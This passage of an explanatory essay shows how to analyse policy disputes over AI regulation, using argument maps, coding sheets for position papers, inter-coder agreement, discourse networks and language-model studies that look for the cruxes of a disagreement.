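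The person who draws the map also decides how many boxes each side gets. In *How number and size of text boxes in argument diagrams affect opinions*, van Amelsvoort and Schilperoord (2018) found that when people had to choose a side from the look of a diagram, they favoured the side with more or larger boxes. When the boxes contained real arguments, the content mattered a great deal, but the number of arguments still influenced people's decisions. The effect of size was less clear. An analyst who splits only one side's reasons into many boxes could therefore sway readers without writing anything false.

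Large maps are hard to read and maintain. When a reader asked Cottier and Shah why one arrow was there, the reply was that some months had passed and the original reason was no longer certain. The reader thought the arrow should point somewhere else, but that connection seemed too weak to fit within the diagram's "clutter budget". Every map has a similar limit, so whoever draws it has to decide what to leave out.

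The choice of sources matters even more than the choice of boxes. Most of the critics' claims in the map of state AI laws come from one essay by someone who studies catastrophic risk and wants federal regulation. If the analyst had started from EPIC or a child-safety group, 1a to 1c might have had no mark of agreement, and objection 3 might have filled half the page.

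## How can position papers be compared systematically?

An argument map drawn from one essay tends to repeat that essay's framing of the dispute. An analyst can get a wider view by comparing position papers, in which organisations tell policymakers what they want and why. The analyst records the same information about each paper so that a second person can check the result.

### The coding sheet

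Position papers being compared should answer the same question. Letters on California's SB 1047 all concern one AI safety bill, and comments to the US telecommunications agency on open-weight models all respond to one set of questions. In February 2025 the White House asked the much broader question of what to put in a national AI Action Plan. It received more than 10,000 replies within about five weeks, from AI laboratories, investors, civil rights groups and thousands of individuals.

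Before reading the papers, the analyst writes a coding sheet, a list of fields to fill in for every document. If the analyst chose the fields while reading, the first persuasive paper might determine what they look for in the others. The sheet below has six fields, with the right-hand column filled in for one demand in the reply from OpenAI (2025).

| Field | What to record | OpenAI on state AI laws |
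|---|---|---|
| Demand | One specific action | Exempt companies that join a voluntary federal partnership from state laws on the security of frontier models |
| Reasons | Each reason as a single claim | (a) States are considering hundreds of AI bills. (b) Differing state laws would slow American companies. (c) China would benefit, because such laws are harder to enforce against Chinese companies. |
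| Premise type | Current fact, forecast, cause, definition or value | (a) is a current fact; (b) and (c) are causes |
| Evidence | What the author cites for each reason | A news report's count of 781 bills for (a); nothing for (b) or (c) |
| Conditions | Terms on which the author would accept the proposal | Companies would give the government information and access in return |
| Left unsaid | Obvious questions without an answer | Should testing stay voluntary if it reveals a serious danger? |

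Each demand gets its own sheet, because one paper usually contains several. The think tank IFP found 4,784 recommendations in the replies to the White House, an average of between six and seven for the 721 organisations it counted.

It helps to copy the author's exact words next to each entry. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), a Harvard working paper on the replies, quotes Anthropic as warning that the theft of one advanced model could "collapse" America's export controls. In its reply, Anthropic (2025) wrote that a theft could "significantly harm" them. Someone who believes the weaker claim may not believe the stronger one.

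### Would a second reader agree?

Filling in some fields takes judgement. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an American coalition, wrote that AI had already cost people jobs, loans and housing. One coder might record this as a current fact because it describes the past, and another might record it as a claim about cause because it blames AI. So two people should fill in the sheets independently and then compare their answers.

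The share of entries on which they agree can be misleading, because even two people who guessed would agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Suppose two coders each decide which of 100 reasons are forecasts. Each calls half of them forecasts, and the two agree on 80. If they had tossed coins instead, they would have agreed on "yes" for about 25 reasons and on "no" for about 25, so chance alone would produce 50% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

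The correction for chance agreement matters most when a category is rare. If two coders each label only 5% of the reasons as being about values, they would agree on 90.5% of the reasons by chance. If they actually agreed on 92%, their kappa would be only about 0.16.

When kappa is low, the coders can look at the entries they disagreed on and write a clearer rule. For example, they might record a claim as a cause if it is about what an action does, and as a forecast if it is about what will happen anyway. They should then test the rule on documents that neither has read. Sometimes a clearer rule won't help because the paper itself is vague.

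### Five replies side by side

The table below reduces each of five replies to one demand and the main reason for it. Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, is a venture capital firm, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) campaigns for civil liberties online. The last three rows are based on the quotations in Carvão and colleagues' paper.

| Author | Demand | Main reason | Premise type |
|---|---|---|---|
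| OpenAI | Exempt companies in a voluntary federal partnership from some state laws | State laws slow American companies and so help China | Cause |
| Anthropic | Build up the government's ability to test powerful models | Within two to four years, models will be much more capable in areas such as biological weapons | Forecast |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Punish people who misuse AI, and spare developers rules based on speculative fears | Complex rules deter small companies and don't make criminals any more liable | Cause |
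| EFF | Let the public comment before agencies buy AI systems | Public comment weeds out bogus products | Cause |
| Leadership Conference | Require audits for bias and assessments of AI's effects | AI has already cost people jobs, loans and housing | Current fact |

With the sheets complete, the analyst compares the authors two at a time, looking first at what they want and then at why.

Sometimes two authors make the same demand for the same reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic both want the government to approve power lines faster, and both warn that AI infrastructure will otherwise go to places where America's rivals have influence. The two companies have no crux here, but they could both be wrong, as both camps were when they underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

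Other groups also want federal law to override state AI laws, but for different reasons. The General Catalyst Institute, which belongs to another venture capital firm, is especially worried about start-ups that can't afford to comply with many sets of rules. *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) likewise presents small companies, or "Little Tech", as a driving force of American innovation. A legislator who wants to split this alliance could start by proposing that states exempt small companies. The investors would then lose much of their stated case, but OpenAI's argument about China would be unaffected.

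Opponents can also share a premise. A federal rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many advanced AI chips those in the middle tier could buy. OpenAI wanted to move many of these countries into the top tier and abolish that tier's caps on computing power. Middle-tier buyers could order just under 1,700 chips without a review, and Anthropic wanted to lower that limit. Both companies want America to stay ahead of China and worry that chips sold to other countries will end up in China. But OpenAI puts more weight on getting the world to build on American AI before Chinese AI spreads, while Anthropic puts more weight on preventing smuggling. This disagreement is about cause and effect, and researchers could investigate how many chips leak through middle-tier countries and whether buyers who face limits turn to Chinese suppliers.

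Finally, two demands can sound opposed without contradicting each other. OpenAI wants companies to work with federal testers on a "purely voluntary" basis, while Carvão and colleagues describe Anthropic as an advocate of mandatory tests. But Anthropic's support for mandatory tests depends on evidence that AI systems pose critical risks to national security, and it wants the government to become able to gather that evidence first. In the meantime, it asked the White House to keep the AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, and build on the institute's agreements with companies. OpenAI suggested that a reimagined version of the same institute could run the voluntary partnership, so the White House could have satisfied both companies in 2025. They might disagree if such evidence were found, but OpenAI didn't say what it would want then.

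The sheets can also reveal a conflict that isn't obvious from the headlines. EFF wants more public control of AI and Andreessen Horowitz wants less regulation, but both could get their way, because EFF's demand is about what government agencies buy and the investor's is about what private developers must do. EFF's demand conflicts instead with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which both want agencies to buy AI faster. The public comment period EFF wants before each purchase would slow that down.

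### Drawing the alliances

Comparing every pair of authors by hand becomes impractical with hundreds of papers. Discourse network analysis partly automates the comparison by linking organisations according to the claims they share. The version described in Leifeld's *Discourse Network Analysis* (2017) records who made each statement, which claim it concerns, whether the speaker accepts or rejects that claim, and the date. To build a congruence network, a computer links two organisations whenever both accept or both reject a claim, and strengthens the link with each further match. A conflict network instead links organisations that take opposite sides on a claim.

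OpenAI and Anthropic can serve as an example, with four claims:

| Claim | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The government should approve power lines faster | Accepts | Accepts |
| Federal agencies should buy AI faster | Accepts | Accepts |
| More countries should be able to buy American chips freely | Accepts | Rejects |
| Federal law should override state AI laws | Accepts | Doesn't mention it |

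The strength of their link is 2 in the congruence network and 1 in the conflict network.

Organisations that address many claims will share some with almost everyone, so Leifeld recommends adjusting for this, for example by dividing the strength of a link by the average number of claims the two organisations address. OpenAI addresses four claims and Anthropic three, so their link of 2 becomes 2 / 3.5, or about 0.57. Leifeld studied a German debate over pensions in which 246 organisations made 7,249 statements about 68 proposals. The adjustment revealed separate coalitions in a network that had previously shown political parties and ministries in the middle, linked to everyone. Leifeld then traced from year to year how one dominant coalition gave way to two opposed ones, and how some organisations later changed sides before the reform of 2001.

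A comparison should record whether each speaker accepts or rejects a claim, because a network built on topics alone would put opponents in the same coalition. OpenAI and Anthropic both discuss DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, but a link between them for "mentions DeepSeek" would not show whether they agree. OpenAI cites the model as a sign that America's lead is shrinking, while Anthropic cites it because it answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the person asking clearly meant harm.

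In *Defining artificial intelligence as a policy problem* (2024), Lemke, Trein and Varone applied discourse network analysis to the debate around Germany's 2018 national AI strategy. They coded 6,421 statements from parliament, two newspapers and 817 comments in a government consultation. In the consultation, companies, business associations and scientists mostly connected AI with technology and commerce. Business and citizen groups focused on different subjects and seemed to talk past each other most of the time.

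Lemke and colleagues also found no strong opposition between business and citizen groups, but their data can't really establish this. They recorded which policy issue each statement was about, but not whether the speaker was for or against anything. A union that wanted strict limits on AI at work and an employer that wanted none would both be linked to "labour". Their finding that the groups emphasised different subjects is sounder, because it depends only on the topics.

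Even with full data, a network shows only who agrees with whom. If the claims are demands, it will place OpenAI next to the General Catalyst Institute on state laws without showing that their reasons differ. Leifeld warns that if the claims are arguments for and against one policy, two camps will appear more or less by design. To find a possible crux, the analyst still has to go back to the sheets and compare the reasons.

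### Counting ten thousand replies

Two groups have used language models to analyse all 10,068 replies that the White House published. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) found that about 93% came from individuals. Around 95% of these individual replies were about AI and copyright, and over 90% were very short and negative. Among the organisations, think tanks tended to focus on security and export controls, and advocacy groups on civil rights, data and intellectual property. The developers of the most advanced models tended to focus on infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement.

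Carvão and colleagues read 45 replies closely and also had a model sort the whole set into six worldviews, such as "accelerationist" and "safety advocate". They found that industry broadly agreed on American leadership and on avoiding a patchwork of state laws. Companies disagreed about open models and how much regulation to accept, and investors were the most hostile to regulation. Civil rights groups and other advocates wanted enforceable audits and a way for people harmed by AI to get redress, which companies rarely raised.

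The worldviews are a convenient summary, but they are less useful for finding cruxes because they mix demands with reasons. Carvão and colleagues count both Meta and Anthropic as "national security hawks", although Meta wants America to export open models and Anthropic wants to restrict the export of some model weights. The label is also very broad, because the model was instructed to apply it to any comment that stressed American leadership in international competition. The White House had asked for a plan to promote that leadership, so many commenters had good reason to mention it whatever policies they wanted.

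The "civil society" group has a similar problem, because it combines individuals, trade associations and large companies outside technology, such as JPMorgan Chase. Since it contains 9,318 replies and IFP counted 9,313 individuals, more than nine in ten must come from individuals, most of them writing about copyright. Averages for this group are therefore a very poor guide to the positions of EFF or the Leadership Conference.

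To check the labels, Carvão and colleagues compared the answers of two language models. The models agreed on the author type for about 99% of replies and on the worldview for 85%, but these figures are not corrected for chance. Almost all the replies come from one type of author, so chance alone would produce roughly 95% agreement on type. Correcting for this gives a kappa of about 0.8, which is still good. The researchers refined the instructions after this comparison, so the 85% may not describe the final labels.

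### Who wrote, and who didn't

I would not call the replies a representative snapshot of American opinion on AI, as Carvão and colleagues do, because the respondents selected themselves. Ninety-three per cent of the American replies came from individuals, compared with only 36% in an Australian consultation on AI, according to *Lost in Translation* (2025). The paper compares three countries and attributes the differences partly to how governments publicised and designed their consultations. Any table of replies leaves out people who never heard about the consultation or had no time to write.

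Organised campaigns distort the numbers in the other direction. If a thousand people send the same letter, a simple count records their argument a thousand times. NITRD, the federal office that published the American replies, had already removed duplicates. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of comments on other federal AI proposals, goes further by leaving out near-identical letters and attachments shorter than two pages, which reduces 13,698 comments to 2,664. Most of the short attachments came from individuals, so the length rule, which is meant to select substantive comments, also excludes most members of the public.

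To find cruxes, it is better to record each distinct argument once and note separately how many people made it. A short reply can still contain a clear demand. Carvão and colleagues discarded 485 replies as too vague, off-topic or unserious, including a request to bring data centres to Utah.

Position papers are also written to persuade a particular reader. The Center for AI Policy's *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) begins by strongly agreeing with the White House that the right policies can secure America's lead in AI. It then warns that the country isn't on track for the bright future the White House describes, because today's AI is insecure and unreliable. A coder who relied on the opening would misclassify the group's position.

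The questions asked in a consultation also shape the responses. Germany's consultation asked for comments on parts of the national AI strategy, so a match between the responses and the strategy doesn't show that the public and the government had the same priorities. The issues that people stressed in their responses had a correlation of 0.90 with those in the strategy, compared with 0.51 for speeches in parliament.

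An entry is hardest to interpret when the paper doesn't mention the subject. Anthropic's reply doesn't mention overriding state laws or the use of copyrighted work to train AI, both of which OpenAI discusses at length. Anthropic may have had no settled view, or disagreed with OpenAI and preferred not to say so, or thought that other subjects mattered more. The sheet should therefore have separate codes for "rejects" and "doesn't mention". Carvão and colleagues say that Amazon sees open models as a vulnerability, but the passage they quote is about using AI for cyber defence and doesn't mention open models.

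A later document sometimes supplies what an earlier one left out. In March 2025, Anthropic asked the government to encourage companies to share more about how they develop and test their models. After the White House published its plan that July, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* called transparency standards for AI development a crucial next step. An analyst who had read only the March reply would have recorded a milder demand, so each sheet needs a date.

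## Can language models find the cruxes in public debate?

Language models can sort thousands of position papers by topic or attitude, as the two analyses of the White House replies did. Finding cruxes is harder because the model has to work out why each person holds a view, including unstated reasons, and then decide which differences matter to the conclusion. Models do this well enough to give an analyst a useful list of candidates, but somebody has to check it.

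*Finding cruxes in T3C* describes an early attempt, an extension to Talk to the City, which is a program that summarises what many speakers think. The extension had a model extract "crux claims" from a sample of AI manifestos and let readers sort them by controversy. But a claim, such as one about the number of state AI bills, can be very controversial without deciding anyone's conclusion. To find out what a conclusion depends on, a model has to reconstruct the argument behind it.

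### From podcasts to premises

Koçak and colleagues did this for the Lex Fridman Podcast, on which guests talk for two or three hours at a time. They covered episodes 1 to 493, apart from two that were unavailable. Two models, from DeepSeek and Anthropic, did each task independently. A third, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared their answers and made the final decision. The work had six steps:

1. Summarise what each guest said about AI's risks and effects.
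2. List the guest's conclusions and the premises behind each one. Label every premise as explicit or implicit, and as a current fact, forecast, cause, definition or value.
3. Pair each optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one on the same topic by a different speaker.
4. Ask whether one person could hold both conclusions. If so, drop the pair.
5. Find the premises on which the two arguments collide.
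6. Separate root disagreements from derivative ones.

A disagreement between two people is derivative if it would disappear once they settled some other disagreement, and a root if it wouldn't. Suppose Ruth and Karim disagree about whether officials can recognise a dangerous model, and therefore also about whether permits would prevent disasters. If they settled the first disagreement, the second would disappear, so only the first is a root.

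The models extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, and 76% of them depended on at least one implicit premise. Koçak and colleagues then compared opposing conclusions in three debates.

| Debate | Pairs compared | Pairs that contradict each other |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 9,182 | 82.0% |
| Jobs | 2,358 | 36.9% |
| AI companions | 1,030 | 25.7% |

In the debate on AI companions, about three quarters of the nominal disagreements were between people who could both be right. Several optimists argued that AI companions relieve loneliness, and several pessimists argued that companies could use people's attachment to an AI to manipulate them. Someone could easily believe both. An analyst who sorted speakers into supporters and critics would count many more disagreements than there are.

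On existential risk, 40.1% of the root disagreements were about causes and 25.7% were about forecasts. Current facts made up 38.6% of the premises but only 19.0% of the roots, and values made up 16.6% of the premises and 11.1% of the roots. Causes and forecasts together therefore made up about 66% of the roots but at most 45% of the premises. The speakers cited many facts that their opponents had no reason to dispute.

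### Three roots, or fewer

The study's main example is a pair of computer scientists, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. In the models' summaries, LeCun concludes that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated and that people can manage them through gradual development and countermeasures, while Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, any more than they can build a perpetual motion machine.

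The models found seven disagreements between the two arguments and classed three as roots:

- Will superintelligence arrive gradually enough for people to improve its guardrails along the way? (forecast)
- Could good AI systems stop rogue ones, or would the first catastrophe be final? (cause)
- Will countermeasures emerge as they did for earlier technologies, if an existential catastrophe allows no second chance? (current fact)

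The other four derive from the first. One is about LeCun's comparison with turbojets, which engineers made safe by refining their designs over decades.

Reducing hours of conversation to three questions is impressive, and anyone who had heard both episodes would probably recognise the dispute, but the models seem to have counted one root of the disagreement twice. In the premises, which Koçak and colleagues print in full, the second and third roots each set one of LeCun's claims against the same claim of Yampolskiy's, that existential risks allow no second chance. If the two men agreed on whether the first serious failure would be recoverable, both disagreements might well disappear. The models also labelled this root once as a cause and once as a current fact, so the percentages for each type depend partly on how finely the models divide an argument.

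The first root has a different problem, which is that the models contrast two forecasts that could both come true. LeCun predicts that superintelligence will arrive gradually, and Yampolskiy predicts that AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves. The two men seem to disagree about a causal question, whether guardrails developed on weaker systems would still work on one that rewrites itself.

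The list may also leave out a disagreement over values, because none of its seven disagreements is about how large a chance of human extinction is worth taking. Yampolskiy wants something close to a guarantee, which he compares to keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more. LeCun's example is turbojets, which became safe enough to fly without anyone proving that they would never fail. Koçak and colleagues point out that both men treat extinction as unacceptable, but people who agree on that can still disagree about how much risk of it to accept.

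### How far to trust the podcast study

The speakers in the study are podcast guests, not policy advocates. In an earlier version, academics and technology executives made up more than 60% of the speakers on AI risk. Koçak and colleagues reply that the guests influence a very large audience, and that a long interview brings out more of a person's reasoning than a short article does. That is a fair defence of the podcast as a source on AI risk, but LeCun and Yampolskiy could agree on the risk and still disagree about licences or liability. An analyst also can't simply run the same instructions on position papers, because the researchers rewrote the instructions many times to suit these models and this podcast, and they say a new debate would need the same work.

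The models also have to guess what speakers left unsaid, which they do by assuming that each argument is coherent and adding whatever premise it needs. A speaker may have had a different premise in mind, or may not have thought the argument through. Koçak and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for speakers who are trying to explain themselves clearly, and it doesn't require those speakers to be sincere. Anyone who reconstructs arguments has to make similar guesses. In the collection of arguments used in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026), about 41% of the premises are implicit.

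Language models can disagree even about whether a premise was stated. One of LeCun's premises was that gradual progress leaves time to develop safety measures. In the earlier version of the podcast study, older models marked this premise as implicit. The newer models marked almost the same premise as explicit. A reader with the transcript could check which label is right in a few minutes.

The low share of values among the roots is harder to interpret. People rarely bother to say that extinction is bad, so a model that works from their words might overlook what they value. The models did look for unstated values, and 42.5% of the value premises they recorded were implicit. The result also fits the 2023 adversarial collaboration, whose two camps differed mostly over causes and forecasts. But Koçak and colleagues cite an earlier test in which language models diagnosed conflicts in short written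 scenarios nearly as well as people did, but attributed too many of them to beliefs about causes. Newer models may no longer make this error, but if they do, it would inflate the study's main result.

Human checking was limited. Two doctoral students extracted arguments from 30 of the summaries on their own, then judged the models' versions. In the first round, one or both had reservations about 11 of 109 arguments. After the researchers improved the system, both students fully accepted 196 of 200 and found nothing made up. This is good evidence for the second step, although accepting a plausible reconstruction is easier than producing it independently. The students started from the models' summaries, so they didn't check whether those matched the interviews. They also didn't check the contradictions or the roots.

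For those later steps, the main evidence is how often the models agreed with each other. On existential risk, the first two models both found the conflict in the final list 74% of the time, and they traced it to exactly the same premises 60% of the time. Both matched the final decision on whether a disagreement was a root in 72.5% of cases. Another run might therefore change many individual results. If such errors are random, a pattern across thousands of pairs can still hold, but an analyst studying one pair of opponents can't rely on them averaging out.

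### Asking a model what its answer depends on

A quicker method would be to ask a model, before it reads or argues anything, what a question depends on. Reber and colleagues tested this with forecasts of 59 college basketball games and 15 news events, such as whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy. A model made nine separate forecasts for each game and about 30 for each news event.

The researchers define a crux as a smaller question on which a model's own forecasts differ, and whose answer could have changed the forecasts' conclusion. This definition suits a machine that can answer the same question many times. To find cruxes, a model compared the forecasts two at a time and listed the factual claims on which each pair disagreed. The researchers then checked this list against the cruxes a model had predicted in advance.

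To score the match, 25 cruxes from each list were pooled, and two cruxes were put in the same group if answering one would answer the other. For the basketball games, 13.4% of the groups contained cruxes from both lists. When the groups were kept the same but the labels showing which list each crux came from were shuffled, the average was 39.2%. For the news events, the figures were 39.9% with the real labels and 70.9% with the shuffled ones.

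The predicted cruxes did worse than the shuffle because the two lists were largely about different things, so items from the same list tended to be grouped together. Before Iowa State played Kentucky, for instance, the model predicted that the forecasts would depend on free throws, but one of the things they actually differed over was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Asking for more specific predictions didn't increase the overlap.

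Taking the cruxes from a single forecast worked better. For the basketball games, the overlap was 18.8%, compared with 25.1% after shuffling. For the news events, a single forecast's cruxes matched the full list about as well as a random sample would. But one forecast covers only part of the list. Five of the nine basketball forecasts together revealed 61% of the distinct cruxes, and seven revealed 83%. Comparing every pair of forecasts for a game cost less than ten cents, so cost is little reason to use only one.

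Reber and colleagues used the results of comparing many forecasts as the standard for judging the other two methods, so that comparison was bound to score best. They haven't tested whether the cruxes it finds help a person decide anything. They also counted every crux equally, so the ones the predictions missed may have had little effect on the forecasts. Most of the models were small, and stronger ones may predict their own disagreements better.

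The method also can't reveal a belief that never varies, which is a more serious limit for public disputes. Ruth's whole case for licences may depend on the assumption that a government can hire competent examiners. If a model made that assumption every time it argued her side, comparing its answers would never show that it was a crux for her. Asking the model to argue Karim's side as well might reveal it.

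### Do the questions move anyone?

Dai and colleagues used betting-market prices as an outside measure of whether a crux mattered. Their CruxBench, published in September 2026, uses 293 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. Each of eight models read up to ten news articles about a question and proposed one crux that should have an answer within a 30-day window. Another model worked out when that answer arrived. The researchers then compared the average market price in the 24 hours before the answer with the average in the 24 hours after. They averaged the size of this shift over all the questions to estimate the value of information (VOI) of each model's cruxes.

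The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits, equivalent to a market moving from 50% to about 57%. A baseline that picked a moment in the window at random scored 0.007 (a move to about 55%), and one that always picked the biggest shift with hindsight scored 0.129 (about 71%). Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing.

No forecaster could reach the hindsight score, because some of the biggest shifts come from surprises. The scores do seem to measure something real. They correlated strongly with the models' general ability (0.90). When the researchers told three other models the answers to Claude's cruxes, those models' average Brier score, a measure of forecasting error on which zero is perfect, fell from 0.198 to 0.176.

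The wording of a crux made a large difference. Traders in one market bet on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude's crux was whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek's was whether they would arrest and charge one. Police arrested two suspects on 25 October, and the market moved by 0.135 bits. When the charges came four days later, it moved by only 0.002 bits, because traders had already reacted to most of the news. Wording matters for policy questions too. "Will regulators find a dangerous model?" could mean that testers report a concern, that the developer confirms it, or that the agency refuses a permit, and each might change different people's minds.

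Other news can move a market on the same day, so Dai and colleagues don't treat the score of any single crux as its true value. The design also rules out testing the latest models, because they might have learned the outcomes during training. A market has only one price, so its movements can't show whether an answer would bring two sides closer together.

### A safe way to use a model

An analyst can start by giving the model both sides' complete texts about the same precise proposal. If the analyst only names the dispute and asks for its cruxes, the model may list sensible questions that neither side's argument depends on. The next step is to ask the model for each side's conclusion and premises, with the exact words that support each premise, and to have it mark anything it inferred. The analyst can then ask whether one person could accept both conclusions before asking where the two sides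 differ.

It is then useful to repeat the request several times in new conversations, with the same texts and instructions, using models from at least two companies. Different models can identify the same supporters of a policy but produce quite different accounts of their reasons. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 1,260 comments about an American rule on which foods shops must stock to accept food stamps. Each model identified supporters and opponents with an average accuracy of between 93% and 96%, but the average number of themes found ranged from 137 for one model to 237 for another. Changing the model also changed the themes more than rewording the instructions did, though partly because models gave similar themes different names.

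Giving every model the same fixed list of 17 themes removed the models' deepest disagreements, but Najera and colleagues argue that the list only hid them, because some comments made several arguments at once and no single label fitted. It is better to let the models' answers differ and read the original passages where they do. In a follow-up with 40 comments, a human reader who had seen all the models' labels often found an interpretation that no model had offered.

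A language model can give nearly the same scores on every run without measuring what it was meant to measure. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, had one model read 348 submissions to the European Union's consultation on AI regulation and score how concerned each respondent was about AI. Five runs gave almost identical scores, but these correlated only weakly (0.03 to 0.18) with the concern the same respondents had reported in a survey. One likely reason is that the model was told to judge whether a text discussed safety risks, while the survey measured how worried the respondent was.

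The last step is to check each proposed crux against the sources. The checker first looks for the passage where the author states the claim. If the model inferred the claim, the checker considers whether the argument would work just as well with a weaker or different premise. The checker then looks for where the other side rejects the claim, since not mentioning it doesn't count as rejecting it. The two forecasts that the models presented as opposing views of LeCun and Yampolskiy would have failed this check.

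The final step is to look for evidence that the author would change their conclusion if the claim turned out to be false. In an essay on the June draft, for example, Bullock predicts that many critics would drop their opposition if the sponsors narrowed the bar on state laws. Most public statements contain no such evidence. Without it, the analyst has found a disagreement but doesn't yet know whether it is a crux.

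## How can an analyst tell whether a stated reason is the real one?

A reason can be true and sincerely believed without anyone's position depending on it. Most organisations never say what would change their minds, so an outside analyst has to judge from how they behave.

### Four ways a reason can mislead

Suppose Karim's trade association tells a Senate committee that it opposes licences for AI developers because they would hurt start-ups.

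An association that says it opposes a bill because it would hurt start-ups may have other reasons. Its lobbyists may emphasize start-ups in testimony because senators like small businesses, even if most of the association's money comes from large companies worried about delay. The association may also belong to a coalition whose members agree on little except start-ups, and mentioning anything else could break up the coalition. Its members may have disliked the bill on the day it appeared, with the staff working out why over the following month. Or the association may be acting out of loyalty to allies who had already opposed the bill.

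People can give a reason that isn't their real one without lying. Those who take a position first and find reasons for it afterwards usually believe those reasons, and someone with no time to study a bill may be wise to follow an ally who has. Public arguments about science can likewise stand in for political ones, as suggested by the title of Issues in Science and Technology's *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics*.

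An analyst can start by checking when a reason was given and to whom. If the association opposed licences in March and first mentioned start-ups in June, concern for start-ups probably didn't decide its position. If it talks to senators about start-ups and to its own members about trade secrets, trade secrets are more likely to be the real reason. Five further checks take more work.

### Does the position move when its objection is met?

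If the association's real concern is start-ups, it should drop or soften its opposition once the sponsors exempt them. Public Knowledge did roughly this when it endorsed the FRONTIER Act after the sponsors narrowed the bar on state laws. An analyst can test the critics of California's SB 1047 the same way, by checking whether their opposition softened after the bill was amended to address their stated objections.

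It is tempting to treat a refusal to move as proof of bad faith, but a refusal proves less than that. Suppose an analyst starts at even odds that start-ups are the association's real reason. If they are, the analyst sees a 70% chance that it will soften after the exemption, because it might have a second objection that is enough on its own. If they aren't, there is still a 10% chance that it will soften, perhaps because it got something else it wanted. Then:

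- If it softens, the chance that start-ups were the real reason rises from 50% to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.05), or about 88%.
- If it doesn't, the chance falls to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.45), or 25%.

So even with these fairly favourable numbers, one in four organisations that refuse to change position had given their real reason. The exemption may also have failed to address their concern. An exemption for companies with less than $10 million in revenue doesn't help a start-up that expects to pass that figure next year. An association that expects another round of amendments also has a good reason to hold out for more.

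### Does it apply the same standard to proposals it likes?

A reason usually depends on a more general rule. If the association says Congress shouldn't license AI until somebody has shown that licences reduce harm, the rule is roughly that new policies need evidence. The analyst can then check whether the association applies that rule to the policies it wants. If it also asks for tax credits for data centres and cites no study of whether they work, it isn't applying the rule consistently.

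In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, Fogelin (2005, first published in 1985) uses this idea to explain what it means to call someone pig-headed. The charge is specifically that the person rejects reasons whose force they would recognise if they had less at stake. The reader who suspected the concerned camp in the 2023 project of special pleading had the same check in mind.

An analyst can mistake a real difference between the two proposals for hypocrisy. Congress can repeal a tax credit that doesn't work, but a start-up that goes bankrupt while waiting for a permit won't come back. The association might hold an unstated rule that a policy needs more evidence in advance if its mistakes would be hard to reverse. That would be a sensible rule, and the analyst can check whether the association also applies it to the release of a dangerous model, which is hard to reverse too.

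### Can it state the other side's case?

The economist Paul Krugman said in an interview that liberals can explain what conservatives think, but that conservatives can't do the same for liberals. Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist, replied on Econlib (2011) that people could test this. In his ideological Turing test, a person tries to pass for a believer in a view they reject, just as a computer tries to pass for a human in Alan Turing's test.

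Caplan proposed to enter a chat room with five randomly chosen liberals who had social science PhDs. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians. If the voters couldn't tell, about one in six would pick the impostor. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman, and added that a fair test has to compare people in the same field.

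Someone who weighed both sides before choosing one should be able to restate the case they rejected, which a person who began with the conclusion never needed to learn. Supporters of that case have to judge the restatement, because readers who share the writer's caricature of it won't notice anything wrong. The sceptics in the 2023 project might have struggled with this, since their summary of the concerned camp's arguments left out the argument that camp put first.

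Passing an ideological Turing test, by arguing convincingly as someone from the other side, may not mean much, because many people can do it. *Both Democrats and Republicans Can Pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned Americans to write 100 words on why they were Democrats or Republicans. Members of both parties were convincing when they wrote as the other. *The ideological turing test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) reports a British version on three divisive topics. According to Product on Purpose's *Ideological Turing Test*, 54% to 71% of the attempts to argue for the other side passed, and the people who passed were less likely to call their opponents ignorant, immoral or irrational. Answering hostile questions for an hour would presumably be harder than writing a short statement.

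People may also do well on the test because they have had more exposure to opposing views. The law professor Ilya Somin pointed out on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, that intellectuals who aren't liberals are surrounded by liberal views and study them at university, while liberal intellectuals can more easily ignore opposing views. A lobbyist who has spent ten years rebutting consumer groups could probably recite their case accurately and still oppose licences for a reason he never gives in his testimony. So the test is better at detecting whether someone is ignorant of the other side's case than whether they are insincere about their own.

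### Will it say in advance what would change its mind?

An analyst can ask a party in advance what evidence would change its position, which makes it harder for the party to explain that evidence away later. A party that objects on principle can fairly decline to answer, since no finding would bear on its objection. But a party that says licences won't work should be able to describe what a working licence system would look like.

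An analyst can start with each side's predictions. Kokotajlo and Erdil ended their November debate with predictions for 2027, which Patel summarised. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects AIs in 2027 that can beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

If AI beats every game on Steam, that will be little evidence for one man's view over the other's, because anyone who expects superintelligence must expect at least that much. A failure would count against both, and more heavily against Kokotajlo. Such predictions can reveal what someone's policy depends on only if that person also says which policy they would support if the prediction failed.

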